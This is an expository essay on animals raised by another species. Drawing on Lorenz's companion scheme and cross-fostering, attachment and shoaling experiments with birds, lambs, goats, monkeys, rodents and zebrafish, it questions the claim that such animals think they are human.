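# Caregiver, Companion, Mate, Rival and Own Kind in Animals Raised by Another Species

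## Cross-rearing and the claim that an animal thinks it is human

Animals raised by another species instead of their own often treat that species as they would otherwise treat their own kind. They may follow, stay near, court or fight its members. Biologists bring this about through cross-fostering, in which they give eggs or newborn young to parents of another species, or through hand-rearing, in which a person takes the parents' place. People who see a goose following its keeper or an owl courting its keeper tend to say that the animal thinks it is human.

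The claim that an animal thinks it is human is hard to apply to a tame jackdaw, a small member of the crow family, kept by the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz. In *The Companion in the Bird's World* (1937), Lorenz reports that the bird directed its social reactions towards hooded crows, courted humans, and gave all its parental behaviour to a young jackdaw. He describes this in one sentence and does not report who had raised the bird or what company it had kept, so the case is an anecdote, though still a useful one.

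People who work with wild animals use this description today. Trgovich (2026), in *'Rescuing' baby animals may amount to kidnapping*, has a passage headed "Looks like a duck, thinks it's a person", and quotes the head of a fawn rescue in South Carolina on a hand-reared fawn that supposedly thinks it is a dog. In *Love at First Sight*, Bird TLC, a rehabilitation centre for Alaskan birds, goes further, claiming that wild animals that become attached to people "will identify as humans". Its example is a magpie that begged for food from people. The begging shows that the magpie looked to people for food, but not whom it would have courted as an adult or what, if anything, it took itself to be. Trgovich also describes a fawn at a clinic in Alberta that cried and tried to follow the staff. Her attachment to people in that first week was not a settled belief about her own species, because after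 the staff put her with other fawns she passed the clinic's test for fear of humans and returned to the wild.

It is simpler to suppose that an animal's social preferences don't reflect a belief about what it is. Lorenz's jackdaw sought the company of crows, courted humans and fed young jackdaws. If each preference revealed such a belief, the bird would have believed itself a crow, a human or a jackdaw depending on what it was doing. Another of Lorenz's birds makes the simpler explanation more attractive. He raised a young budgerigar in isolation with a celluloid ball hanging in its cage. The bird stayed close to the ball, preened it as though it had feathers and eventually courted it. It treated the ball as the head of another budgerigar. Male budgerigars grip their partner's lower back with a foot during courtship, and this bird reached for where the back would have been and closed its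 claw on air. Nobody would say that it thought it was a ball. It had learned to treat a ball as a partner, and many animals said to think they are human may likewise only have learned to treat humans as partners.

The learning involved is usually called imprinting. McCabe, in *Imprinting*, defines it as learning in which an animal encounters an object and then restricts its social preferences to that object. Chamberlain, Kacelnik and colleagues, in *A systematic review of methodologies for studying behavioral imprinting*, add that the exposure brings no reward. Filial imprinting fixes which object a young animal follows and stays near, while sexual imprinting shapes which kind of animal it later prefers as a mate. Both have a sensitive period, a stretch of development when exposure has an effect it would not have at other ages. *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before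 hatching* puts the sensitive period for filial imprinting in domestic chicks at roughly the first three days.

Lorenz held that the period for imprinting was strictly bounded and the result wholly irreversible. Later research has softened both claims. Bateson (2017), in *Imprinting and Attachment*, rejects the idea that the period begins and ends at fixed ages, and argues that experience brings it to an end. A chick becomes familiar with whatever is around it, which may be a hen, other chicks or the walls of its cage, and once it can tell the familiar from the strange it avoids the strange. Enforced contact with something new can wear down this avoidance until the bird forms a new preference. The learning also takes time. In experiments that McCabe (2026) reviews in *Filial Imprinting*, fifteen minutes with a rotating, lit-up box or cylinder gave chicks a preference that lasted at least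 two days, but longer training made the preference more resistant to a later meeting with a different object. An animal that has lived with people and shows a strong preference at one age may therefore not show the same preference at another.

### Lorenz's five companions

Lorenz's 1937 paper is his own English abridgement of his 209-page German monograph of 1935. Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen (2023) write in *A new foundation for the study of bird behaviour* that the monograph laid the foundations of ethology. Lorenz took its central term, *Kumpan*, from Jakob von Uexküll, a physiologist who studied how the world appears to different animals. A Kumpan is a companion for one kind of activity only, such as a drinking companion. Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen judge that other researchers soon superseded most of the paper's concepts, that Lorenz himself rarely returned to it, and that the observations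 have lasted better than the theory. The companion scheme is therefore best read as a list of relations that an observer should keep apart.

Lorenz describes five companions. A young bird begs from its parent-companion, takes food from it, follows it and responds to its warnings. A bird feeds, broods, leads and defends its child-companion, and cleans the young bird's nest. It mates with its sex-companion, builds a nest with it and takes turns with it at sitting. The social companion is a member of the flock. The bird catches its moods, follows it, heeds its alarms, joins it in attacks on enemies and holds a rank in relation to it. The brother-and-sister-companion has much the same functions, but among nest mates. Lorenz also lists the response to a companion's disappearance under every heading except that of the parent. The five include neither a rival nor the bird itself, although competition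 is covered under rank.

Lorenz divided one fellow bird into several companions, reasoning from a contrast with people. A person treats a friend consistently because the person knows it is the same friend in different settings. Lorenz proposed that a bird could be just as consistent without knowing this. Each of its instinctive reactions responds to its own small set of stimuli, which he called a releaser when the stimuli come from a feature or movement that evolved to trigger the reaction. For example, a duckling in nature has all the releasers for parental care, so the mother directs her separate caring reactions at the same duckling.

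An experimenter can test this by supplying an object that has only some of the stimuli. Lorenz did so by accident when he carried a wet black bathing suit past his tame jackdaws. They attacked him just as they did when he gripped a live jackdaw, because something black, glistening and dangling was enough to provoke them. His best example is a female mallard with newly hatched young. She defends a duckling when she hears its distress call, which is almost the same across duck species. Whether she lets it stay near her depends on the pattern of its down, which varies between species. So when a Muscovy duckling cried out in Lorenz's hand, the mallard came to its rescue, but when it tried to mix with her brood, she attacked it and could even kill it.

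Lorenz concluded from cases like this that a bird perceives a fellow bird as a different thing in each function that an experiment can separate, and cannot perceive it as one unit. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A mallard could perceive one duckling throughout and still respond to its voice in one way and its plumage in another, much as a person may feel sorry for a crying child and not want it at the table. The experiment does show that consistent treatment can be explained without assuming a unified perception. Consistent treatment therefore does not prove that a bird has a unified perception, still less a concept of "my kind".

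Lorenz himself warned against extending the argument to every bird, because once a bird recognises a particular individual, that acquaintance can link the reactions. He compared a tame jackdaw, whose defence of another bird did not depend on which bird it was, with a tame raven, whose defence did. The jackdaw flew at him when he gripped another jackdaw, even though it hated that individual and had recently mistreated it so badly that he had to separate the two. When he gripped a young raven that the tame raven disliked, the tame raven pecked at the victim. But when its own mate became tangled in some knitting, it furiously attacked the servant who was trying to free her. A mallard mother's defence changes from the jackdaw's kind to the raven's within a single season. By six or seven weeks after hatching, she knows her own ducklings and her defence depends on that knowledge.

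In Lorenz's view, imprinting does something similar at the level of the species. He wrote that its chief biological task was to establish "a sort of consciousness of species" in the young bird, though he apologised for using the word "consciousness" so broadly. His claim was narrower than the popular one that an animal thinks it is human. A duckling follows its mother, and a year later the grown bird courts a stranger of the same species. It must therefore have learned from its mother features that she shares with other members of her species. The species here is a class of others towards whom the bird behaves in certain ways. Lorenz made no claim about whether the bird places itself in that class. He used the jackdaw to show that when normal imprinting fails, different species serve different social functions for the bird, instead of one species serving them all.

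Some of his other birds also divided their behaviour between species, though less dramatically. A gosling went to a turkey hen for warmth but followed people. Hand-reared geese ignored other geese on the ground but flew after them in the air. A Muscovy drake hatched by geese kept company with Muscovy ducks but courted geese.

Researchers still disagree about how deep such divisions go. Bolhuis, in *Mechanisms of avian imprinting* (1991), reads the later research as evidence that filial and sexual imprinting are different processes, perhaps with some overlap. *Is imprinting such a special case?* (1990) gives a more unified account, in which the animal forms an internal representation of the familiar object that comes to control filial behaviour and, much later, sexual behaviour. A single representation would have led the jackdaw to court whatever it had first followed. If that representation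 also governed its choice of company, the jackdaw would have courted hooded crows. Either the bird had formed more than one representation, at different ages and from different animals, or something besides early exposure affected its behaviour. One tame bird with no recorded history cannot show which explanation is right, so researchers turned to experiments.

### What a cross-fostering experiment can show

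In the basic design, the experimenter moves eggs or hatchlings of one species into the nests of another and leaves a comparison group with parents of its own species. When the young are old enough, each chooses between a member of its own species and a member of the foster species. If the groups differ only in their rearing, any difference in their choices is due to the rearing. A fuller version moves young in both directions, in case one species is more attractive to everybody because it is brighter or livelier. Some of the comparison group should also be moved to other nests of their own species, to check whether the move itself has an effect.

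Rearing is hard to treat as a single factor, because foster parents may differ from natural parents in behaviour as well as appearance. Male zebra finches, small songbirds that experimenters often place with Bengalese finches, come to prefer the species that raised them, but they form the preference more readily for their own species. The standard explanation was an inborn bias. In *Behavioural Differences Between Zebrafinch and Bengalese Finch (Foster) Parents Raising Zebrafinch Offspring* (1982), ten Cate observed that this explanation presupposes that both species treat young zebra finches alike. If one species feeds or chases the young more, they interact more with that species, and the apparent inborn bias may result from the parents' behaviour.

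A related problem is that when a whole clutch is moved to foster parents, each chick still grows up in the daily company of its own species. McCabe cites work on Japanese quail in which young males preferred females that looked slightly different from the males' own nest mates, so their preference depended on how the nest mates looked. An experimenter can avoid this by placing a single egg in a foster brood, but the chick then has foster siblings as well as foster parents, and a later preference for the foster species could come from either.

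After the birds leave the nest and before they are tested, some experimenters keep them alone, some house them with their own species, and some house them with the foster species. When a male zebra finch has been raised by Bengalese finches, the species of the first female he lives with as an adult can change which species he later prefers. A choice test in adulthood therefore measures the combined effect of early rearing and later experience. Hand-reared animals are seldom housed in any fixed way during this period, and a keeper who says that an animal "was raised by people" may be leaving out later months that affected its preferences.

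The animals offered in the test can also influence the result. Chamberlain and colleagues surveyed 192 imprinting experiments and found that 88 per cent of those on sexual imprinting used live animals as stimuli, compared with 18 per cent of those on filial imprinting. A live female may respond to the courtship of a male whose displays she recognises and ignore or attack one whose displays she does not. If a male ends up beside the female who responded to him, the result reflects her preference as well as his.

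Stuffed or artificial models remove that influence, but the result still depends on which alternative is offered alongside the familiar model. Johnston and Gottlieb (1981), in *Development of visual species identification in ducklings*, let day-old domestic mallard ducklings follow a stuffed mallard hen for twenty minutes and later gave them a choice between that hen and another model, with both silent. The ducklings preferred the mallard to a red-and-white striped box and to a stuffed pintail, another species of duck. They showed no preference between the mallard and a stuffed redhead, a third species, even after a full day of brooding under the mallard model or about two hours of training. A test using only the box would have suggested that ducklings learn to prefer their own species by sight. Similarly, the jackdaw's courtship of humans rather than jackdaws does not show how well it distinguished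 among kinds of crow, or whether it did so at all.

The same measurement can reflect different relations. Chamberlain and colleagues found that most studies of filial imprinting score either following or time spent near a stimulus, and about a third of sexual-imprinting studies also rely on proximity. But an adult may stand beside another animal because it wants a mate, wants company or finds that animal less alarming than the alternative. Courtship displays and attempts to mate are better evidence of sexual preference, and 45 per cent of the sexual-imprinting studies counted them.

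The claim that an animal thinks it is human therefore raises at least six separate questions, each with its own kind of evidence. Lorenz's report on the jackdaw answers two of them.

| Question | Behaviour that would answer it | Lorenz's jackdaw |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it seek for care and safety? | When young or frightened, it begs from, follows or runs to one animal rather than another, and calls when that animal leaves | Not reported |
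| Whom does it keep company with? | It rests, feeds and travels with one kind at times when care, mating and fighting are not at stake | Hooded crows |
| Whom does it court? | It directs courtship displays and mating attempts at one kind when both kinds are within reach | Humans |
| Whom does it fight as a rival? | It threatens or attacks one kind over a mate or a territory and leaves the other kind alone | Not reported |
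| Can it tell its own species from others? | It responds differently to its own species and to a similar one, whichever of the two it prefers | Unclear: it cared for a young jackdaw, but Lorenz reports no comparison with other young |
| Does it count itself as a member of a kind? | It sorts itself, as well as others, into one of two groups, in a task that attraction or familiarity alone could not solve | No test |

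## Whom a young animal seeks for care and safety

When a frightened animal runs to the keeper who raised it, it may prefer people in general or have a bond with that keeper. Testing the animal with a stranger while the keeper is away can help distinguish the two. If it settles just as well beside the stranger, it has a general preference for people, which filial imprinting can produce. If it keeps calling until the keeper returns, it has an attachment, a lasting bond to a particular individual whom it seeks for safety and misses when that individual is away.

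The border between filial imprinting and attachment isn't sharp. Bolhuis, in *Mechanisms of avian imprinting*, allows that filial imprinting can settle on "a particular object or class of objects", and a particular object can be an individual. In one experiment he reviews, Kent kept chicks with a live hen for three days, after which they preferred her to another hen. But four hours apart from her removed the preference, and three days with a different hen reversed it. These chicks recognised an individual, but they weren't attached to her in the full sense because the bond didn't last.

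### The gosling and the turkey hen

A young animal can also seek warmth from one species while following another, as one of Lorenz's goslings did. In 1936 he kept a young greylag goose away from its own kind for more than a week, with an electric heater for warmth, until he was sure that it followed people. He then gave it to a turkey hen, and it soon went to her for warmth instead. For two weeks it stayed near her when Lorenz was out of sight, but left her to follow him when he walked past. He tried this only three times, for about a minute each, so that the trials themselves would not teach the gosling to follow him. Once it needed less warming, it left the hen for good, waited around his front door and tried to follow any person who came out.

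The gosling ran straight after Lorenz, as goslings run after their parents, but only kept casually near the turkey. Lorenz suspected that it never properly followed her and went to her just to get warm. It had no single caregiver, and an observer would have named the turkey or Lorenz depending on whether the gosling was under the turkey or out on a walk. Since it waited at the door for any human being, the story is evidence of a preference for people and not of an attachment to Lorenz.

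Lorenz told the story to prove that imprinting is irreversible, but one gosling is not enough to prove that. Salzen and Meyer, whose work Bolhuis also reviews, hung a coloured ball in the cages of young chicks for three days, then replaced it with a ball of another colour for three more. The chicks switched their preference to the second ball. When Cherfas and Scott repeated the experiment, the switch did not last once the chicks had spent three days alone. The chicks had apparently kept a memory of the first ball even while they preferred the second. The gosling had spent its first week among people, so it may have kept a similar memory of them while it lived with the turkey.

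### How a young bird settles on what to follow

Species differ in what their young will accept as a parent. Lorenz found that curlews hatched in an incubator only tried to escape from their keeper, even though they had never seen another living creature. A newly hatched greylag gosling greets almost anything that moves or makes a sound, then follows it. Lorenz thought reports of goslings following boats were credible.

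Mallards fall between these extremes. When Lorenz had a Muscovy duck hatch mallard eggs, the ducklings ran away from her as soon as they could. Yet mallard ducklings readily accept a white domestic duck, which looks less like their mother than a Muscovy does. Domestic ducks descend from mallards and have kept much the same call, so Lorenz guessed that the ducklings were responding to the call. He quacked to seven ducklings while they dried under a heater, and they followed him as closely as they would have followed their mother. If he stopped quacking for long, they gave the call of lost ducklings. They accepted him when he was silent only much later, after they had learned what he looked like.

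Researchers have worked out this combination of early bias and learning in most detail in domestic chicks. They usually hatch the chicks in the dark, show them a conspicuous object for an hour or two when they are about a day old, return them to the dark, and later test whether they approach that object or a new one. Some researchers also count distress calls, which become less frequent when the familiar object is there.

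Bolhuis, Johnson and Horn tested what chicks prefer before they have had anything to learn from. They put day-old chicks in running wheels in complete darkness for two one-hour sessions, then offered them a rotating red box and a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild relative of the domestic hen. Two hours after the sessions, the chicks had no significant preference. A day after the sessions, chicks that had still never seen a hen preferred the stuffed fowl. The preference did not develop in chicks left undisturbed in the dark. Although it is often described as inborn, it required some nonspecific stimulation roughly between 20 and 40 hours after hatching.

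Johnson and Horn then tried to find out what attracted the chicks to the stuffed hen. They gave chicks a choice between an intact hen and damaged versions, including one with its parts put together wrongly and one that was just scraps of pelt stuck to a rotating box. The chicks preferred the intact hen only when the alternative had no recognisable fowl features left, and a head and neck alone attracted them as much as the whole bird. They also did not prefer the hen to a stuffed duck or a stuffed polecat, a predator related to the weasel. The bias leads a chick towards almost any animal with a head and neck, which is exact enough in a farmyard because the nearest such animal is normally its mother.

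The rest of the preference is learned. Chicks shifted towards whichever object they were trained with, the box or the hen, and the gap between the two groups was as large a day later. Over the same day, both groups also moved towards the hen as the bias developed. Chicks that already preferred the hen could still learn the features of the red box, so the bias does not stop them from learning about other things.

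Brain lesions give more direct evidence that the two processes are separate. Damage to a small region of the forebrain, the intermediate and medial hyperstriatum ventrale, prevented chicks from forming a preference for the object they had been shown, but left their bias towards the hen intact. Chicks with this damage that were trained with one of two stuffed hens did not prefer the familiar one. They could still learn a task rewarded by the sight of the training object, so the damage had not simply made objects unattractive. In Bolhuis's interpretation, one system draws the chick to animals of roughly the right shape and another learns which of them to stay with, so neither needs information about what the chick itself is.

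The two systems together may explain why some early preferences are hard to change. Boakes and Panter kept some chicks with a live hen and others with a moving toy windmill for their first two days, then gave all of them three days with a moving cup. Only the windmill chicks became attached to the cup. If a person's head and neck engage the same bias as a hen's, a chick that meets a person first may keep that preference more firmly than a chick that meets a box first.

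### Testing for attachment

The best-known test of attachment in human infants is the psychologist Mary Ainsworth's Strange Situation, in which an infant plays in an unfamiliar room while a parent and a stranger come and go. Researchers look for four signs: the infant seeks to be close to the parent, becomes distressed when the parent leaves, calms down when the parent returns, and explores more freely while the parent is there, which Ainsworth called using the parent as a secure base. Chisholm, Fairbanks and colleagues point out that primatologists disagree about whether to use the word "attachment" for relationships between animals, but researchers can still measure the four signs without settling that dispute.

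These signs mean little without a comparison. A sheep dislikes being alone, so it may bleat when any companion leaves and calm down when any companion arrives. Nowak, Gaudin and colleagues (2015), in *Juveniles do not display social preferences without mother*, therefore tested each lamb with two partners. Some lambs had grown up with their mothers and others only with lambs of the same age. In an unfamiliar place, the researchers reunited each mothered lamb with its mother and then took her away, and did the same with another ewe that had young. The lamb went eagerly to its mother, and called and moved about more when she left, but it did not react to the other ewe. The researchers tested each motherless lamb with the lamb it usually stayed closest to and the one it usually stayed furthest from. It showed no special reaction to either.

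In a further test, each lamb could stand near three familiar lambs or three unfamiliar ones. The mothered lambs spent more time near the familiar group, but the motherless ones showed no preference. The motherless lambs had still huddled together in their pen and done most things at the same time, so an animal can be drawn to its own species without being attached to any one individual. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the mother helps to shape a lamb's other social preferences. They published the work as a conference abstract without group sizes or measurements, so the strength of the effects is hard to judge.

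A single companion seems to do better than a group. Gaudin, Chaillou and colleagues, in *All bonds are not alike*, compared lambs raised by their mothers with lambs that grew up with a peer or an inanimate object. They measured distress, closeness and exploration in the home pen and in a new place, and tested whether the lambs came to prefer a place where they had met their companion. The lambs had a secure attachment to the mother, an altered form of that attachment to the peer, and a weaker tie to the object. Lambs raised with an object showed no distress when it was removed from the home pen and no preference for the place where they had met it. The object was familiar, and familiarity alone can make an animal stay near something.

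### Lambs and their human caregivers

By these standards, hand-fed lambs become attached to people. *Do Lambs Perceive Regular Human Stroking as Pleasant?* reports on 22 three-week-old lambs, each tested alone, then with its caregiver crouching in the pen, then alone again.

| Average on the first day | Alone | With caregiver | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 47.5 | 8.9 | 39.9 |
| Zones of the pen crossed | 41.3 | 11.5 | 30.6 |
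| Seconds in the area where the caregiver crouched | 26.1 | 96.6 | 47.6 |

The lambs sought the caregiver, calmed down beside her and became agitated again when she left. But she was compared only with an empty pen, so a lamb that wanted any company at all might have behaved in much the same way. A choice between people is needed to show that the caregiver herself matters, and lambs of this age do choose their own caregiver over another familiar person who has not looked after them.

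In *Behavioral evidence of heterospecific bonding between the lamb and the human caregiver*, Guesdon, Nowak and colleagues studied 24 female lambs that a woman fed and stroked every day from birth. At four weeks, both a separation test and a choice test indicated a strong bond with her. The researchers later isolated the lambs for three hours and then let some of them meet her at intervals. Her visits calmed the lambs equally whether or not she stroked them. The visits also activated cells in the hypothalamus that produce oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding between ewes and lambs. The researchers suggest that similar hormonal mechanisms support lambs' bonds with people and with sheep.

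A lamb that seeks out its human caregiver may be attached to her, or it may only have learned that she brings milk. The thesis *Behavioural mechanisms underlying the affinity to the caregiver in artificially suckled lambs* compares these explanations. If the lamb is attached, its affinity should need no separate reward, and the caregiver should calm it and encourage it to explore. If it has only learned an association, its affinity should depend on pairing her with something like food. The thesis does not treat the explanations as exclusive, and they are hard to distinguish in practice. Lambs can bond with a person who strokes them without feeding them, which counts against milk as the whole explanation, but stroking may itself be a reward.

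The review *Filial attachment in sheep* finds that lambs can become attached to ewes and to people, but not at the same time, because a mother's presence strongly reduces a lamb's interest in people. The person seems to take the missing mother's place. This fits farmers' experience that bottle-fed orphans follow them around and lambs with mothers do not.

### Food, comfort and the choice of a caregiver

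Early suckling may help newborn lambs form a preference for their mothers. *Neonatal Suckling, Oxytocin, and Early Infant Attachment to the Mother* describes an experiment in which some lambs could suckle from birth and others had to wait two, four or six hours. At a day old, each lamb could go to its mother or to an unfamiliar ewe. Lambs that had suckled freely or waited two hours spent more time near their mothers than near the other ewe, but those that had waited longer did not. Six of the 13 lambs that had suckled freely clearly preferred their mothers, compared with two of the ten that had waited six hours. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the experiment is only modest evidence that early suckling matters.

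A newborn lamb can clearly choose one ewe before it is attached to her. At a day old, it goes to the ewe that behaves like a welcoming mother, bleating softly and not threatening it. When experimenters removed the sense of smell from the two ewes it could choose between, before they gave birth, neither ewe could tell her own lamb from a strange one and both accepted any lamb. The lambs then showed no preference between them. By two days old, a lamb can recognise its mother's voice. The lamb therefore begins by preferring ewes that behave in a certain way, and its bond to one ewe develops from that preference.

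Food mattered much less in Harry Harlow's experiments on rhesus monkeys. I-LABS's *Research With Monkeys* describes how he took infants from their mothers immediately after birth and put them in cages with two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in terry cloth. Half the infants got milk from the cloth mother and half from the wire one, but both groups clung to the cloth mother. In *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959), Harlow concluded that contact comfort was a prime requirement for an infant's love and that nursing had little or no part in it. Much like the gosling, infants fed by the wire mother went to one figure for milk and another for comfort.

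A young animal can become attached to an object that does not resemble an animal at all. In *Infant Monkey Heart Rate*, Candland and Mason (1968) studied two geladas and two macaques, about seven months old, that had lived alone since soon after birth with a terry-cloth towel always in the cage. They clung to the towel, did various things to get at it and were visibly calmer when they had it. Bastian (2003) notes that infant monkeys without mothers also bond with peers and with artificial surrogates. Peer-raised monkeys avoid many of the social deficits of monkeys raised without other monkeys, but they cling a great deal and have high levels of stress hormones, so an infant can evidently be attached to a poor substitute for a mother.

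Attachment can begin in adulthood. Gácsi, Topál and colleagues (2001), in *Attachment behavior of adult dogs living in rescue centers*, put 60 adult shelter dogs through a version of the Strange Situation. Forty of the dogs had first spent three ten-minute sessions with a human handler, which was enough for them to show signs of attachment to the handler. These dogs were long past the age at which a chick or gosling imprints, and half an hour with a person is unlikely to have changed which species they took themselves to belong to.

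### Does an attached animal take itself for human?

An animal can become attached to a caregiver it does not count as its own kind. A bottle-fed lamb follows its keeper, cries at the gate and calms down when she comes back. People who say that the lamb thinks it is human are usually describing this attachment. Their conclusion depends on the false and usually unstated assumption that animals become attached only to those they count as their own kind.

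A child who grows up with a family dog can show all four signs of attachment to it while knowing that she is human and it is a dog. She might run to the dog during a thunderstorm, cry when it has to stay at the vet's, settle when it comes home, and go to the far end of the garden only if it comes too.

The lamb would cry at the gate whether or not it had any view about its species, so its crying is not evidence that it thinks it is human. The child also has human parents, whereas the lamb has only its keeper, and this difference may affect what each learns. But it would show that the lamb thinks it is human only if an animal learns what it is from whoever raises it. If that were true, the evidence would be the lamb's upbringing, and its crying would add nothing.

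The child also has words and categories that a lamb may lack, but this further weakens the claim about the lamb. A lamb with no notion of kinds cannot take itself for a human or a sheep. If it does have such a notion, then like the child it could be attached to a member of one kind while counting itself a member of another.

Hand-rearing can attach a young animal to a caregiver of another species, so the attachment does not show that the animal believes they are the same species. People are tempted to assume it does because, outside farms, laboratories and rescue centres, the animal that warms, feeds and protects a young mammal is nearly always its mother.

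## Whom an animal keeps company with

An animal's social companions are the animals it rests, grazes, flocks or plays with when care, mating and fighting are not at stake. A weaned lamb, for example, no longer needs milk but usually still grazes and lies down beside other animals. The better a test excludes those other motives, the better it measures companionship. An experimenter can wait until the animal feeds itself and offer it companions of its own sex, though that doesn't remove every other motive.

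An animal that stays close to another may want that individual, an animal of that kind, or any company at all. Beery and Shambaugh (2021), in *Comparative Assessment of Familiarity/Novelty Preferences in Rodents*, separated a liking for company from a liking for a known companion in five species. Each rodent lived with a cage-mate of its own sex, then spent three hours in a three-chambered box with the cage-mate tethered at one end and a stranger of the same species and sex tethered at the other.

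| Species | Share of the test spent next to either animal | Share of that time spent next to the cage-mate |
|---|---|---|
| Prairie vole | 60% | 93% |
| Meadow vole | 36% | 87% |
| Degu | 49% | 52% |
| Rat | 9% | 61% |
| Mouse | 8% | 55% |

Degus, South American rodents that share burrows, spent almost the whole test in a chamber with another animal, but they showed no preference between cage-mate and stranger. The voles also huddled a great deal, but nearly always with the cage-mate. How much an animal wants company is therefore a poor guide to whether it cares who provides it.

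To test whether a lamb raised with one goat likes goats in general, and not just that one, an experimenter has to offer it goats and sheep it has never met.

### Lambs and kids raised in pairs

Price and Tomlinson (1979), in *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, studied 27 male lambs and 27 male kids. They took the animals from their mothers at birth, before any had suckled, and raised them in pairs without foster mothers. Fifteen pairs consisted of a lamb and a kid, and the rest were same-species pairs that served as controls. Each pair had its own pen, with walls that hid it from its neighbours. After a first day of bottle-feeding, the animals drank from nipples connected to jugs outside the pen.

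When the animals were about eight months old, the researchers released them one at a time into a pasture with two wire enclosures 27 metres apart. One enclosure held six male goats and the other six rams, all of the same age and breeds as the test animals. Each animal went in at sunset, and the next day observers watched it for three or four separate hours, recording how long it stood within a metre of either enclosure. On average, the animals spent 82 per cent of the time beside one herd or the other. Of the 51 animals, 49 clearly preferred one herd, spending more than three-quarters of their time at the enclosures beside it.

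Lambs raised with a kid spent more of their time with the goats in the enclosures than control lambs did, and kids raised with a lamb spent more of theirs with the sheep than control kids did. These goats and sheep were strangers, so living with one pen-mate had been enough to create a preference that extended to others of its species.

The preference didn't last. On 1 March the researchers put all the test animals in one mixed group, and five weeks later they moved the two species to separate pastures. They repeated the test after the animals had spent 34 to 90 days with only their own species, and found no significant difference between the cross-reared animals and the controls. Goats that had spent at least 57 days with other goats had switched more completely than goats retested earlier. The sheep showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant.

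Price and Tomlinson concluded that roughly 60 to 90 days among its own species is enough to reverse an animal's long-standing preference. The time needed may be longer, because the animals had already mixed with their own species for five weeks before the count began. The cross-reared animals also lost their old pen-mates when the species were separated. No mixed pairs stayed together for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the new company and how much from losing the old.

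The behaviour of the two herds makes the results harder to interpret. When a test animal arrived, the goats called more, became sexually active, paced alongside it and reared up against the fence. The sheep mostly ignored it. Three of the 11 control sheep clearly preferred the goats in the first test, although they had never met a goat before. In the second test, four of nine did. *Mind the fish* notes that zebrafish also tend to prefer more active shoals.

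The goats were livelier than the sheep, but this cannot explain why animals with different upbringings chose differently, since all of them chose between the same two herds. It does make any one animal's choice ambiguous, because a sheep standing by the goats may have learned to like goats or may have been attracted by their activity. The goats' liveliness also weakens the evidence for the reversal. Kids raised with lambs had two reasons to return to goats, their recent company and the livelier herd. Among the sheep, so many controls chose the goats in the second test that a cross-reared sheep could resemble them without having come to prefer sheep.

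Using only males did not keep sex and rivalry out of the test. The goats engaged in sexual activity, and one of Price and Tomlinson's photographs shows a sheep, raised with a goat, fighting a goat from the herd.

### A known partner or a preferred species

Right after the first test, Price and Tomlinson released nine pairs of pen-mates into the pasture together. Five pairs were mixed, three were sheep and one was goats. The partners stayed within three metres of each other 90 per cent of the time. They spent 41 per cent of their time with the herds, compared with 90 per cent when each had been alone.

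In seven of the nine pairs, the partners had strongly preferred opposite herds when tested alone. When tested together, they were at different herds only 6 per cent of the time. At least one partner in each of those pairs must have largely given up its preferred herd to stay with the animal it knew. Only five pairs were mixed, so at least two of the seven were same-species pairs. Partners could therefore disagree even when neither had grown up with the other species.

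The partner had an advantage over the herds because no fence stood in the way. A strange sheep or goat loose in the pasture might also have been attractive company, but the researchers didn't test one. Other experiments suggest that familiarity does matter to lambs. *The Effects of Prenatal Stocking Densities on the Fear Responses and Sociality* reviews work in which lambs two to three weeks old called less beside a lamb they knew than beside a stranger, even after five days apart from the familiar one. The goat kids in that paper's own experiment made no such distinction, possibly because they were too frightened. The motherless lambs that Nowak and colleagues raised in a group had no special companion, so growing up as one of a pair may have strengthened the tie between Price and Tomlinson's animals.

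A foster mother may have a more lasting effect than a pen-mate. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) describes lambs and kids raised in mixed groups by mothers of the other species. They played and groomed like the foster species, but their aggression, browsing, climbing and calls remained typical of their own. The animals later lived for three years with only their own species. The females came to prefer mates of their own species but kept some social interest in females of the foster species. The males still preferred females of the foster species as company and as mates.

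Price and Tomlinson's males changed within months. In *Mothers determine sexual preferences* (1998), Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues attribute the lasting effect in males to the emotional bond with the mother, which Price and Tomlinson's animals never had. The tests also differed. Price and Tomlinson offered males the company of other males, whereas the later researchers measured males' preferences for females, whom a male may approach as mates as well as companions.

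### Looks, numbers and habit

An animal can also learn to prefer a look unrelated to species. Raymond Engeszer, David Parichy and Michael Ryan showed this in a 2004 University of Texas at Austin paper, *Zebrafish choose adult companions based on experience as juveniles*. They used striped and unstriped zebrafish, which differ by a change in one gene, and raised each fish with three others, either of its own pattern or of the other one. As an adult, each fish could swim towards four striped fish at one end of a tank or four unstriped fish at the other. Both groups were behind plastic that blocked sounds and chemical cues.

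The fish stayed near groups with the pattern they had grown up with, whatever their own pattern, in some cases for 595 of 600 seconds. Striped fish raised with unstriped fish, for example, preferred the unstriped group. *Mind the fish* adds that new companions do not reverse this preference once it has formed, so not all animals are as flexible as Price and Tomlinson's sheep and goats.

Zebrafish also prefer fish they know, but they choose strangers if the group of strangers is large enough. In *Decision-making in shoaling*, they interacted more with four familiar fish than with four strangers. They had no clear preference when there were five or six strangers, and they preferred the strangers when there were seven or eight. With eight strangers, they spent only 30 per cent of their interaction time with the familiar fish.

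Danger can also change the choice. Mukherjee and Bhat (2023), in *What drives mixed-species shoaling among wild zebrafish?*, caught zebrafish in a canal in West Bengal, where they swim in mixed shoals with two larger species, flying barbs and whitespots. The zebrafish preferred their own species to a shoal of only flying barbs, but had no clear preference between five zebrafish and a mixed shoal of five that included two or three zebrafish. With a predatory snakehead present, they spent an average of 297 seconds with a mixed shoal, compared with 169 seconds without one. When snakeheads could attack either zebrafish or flying barbs, they tended to strike at the barbs first, so a zebrafish may be safer among barbs.

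Mukherjee and Bhat also tested whether familiarity or species mattered more to zebrafish. The fish strongly preferred familiar zebrafish to unfamiliar ones, but showed no preference between a familiar mixed shoal and unfamiliar zebrafish. An experiment that offered only strangers, or only familiar fish, would have missed the effect of familiarity.

Even a consistent preference for one's own species can have an ordinary explanation. Chub, a European freshwater fish, spend more time with a shoal the more chub it contains. Ward, Axford and Krause (2002), in *Mixed-species shoaling in fish*, suggest two reasons. Minnows outcompete chub of similar size for food, and a fish that looks different from the rest of its shoal is easier for a predator to pick out. A chub can benefit from the preference without knowing either reason.

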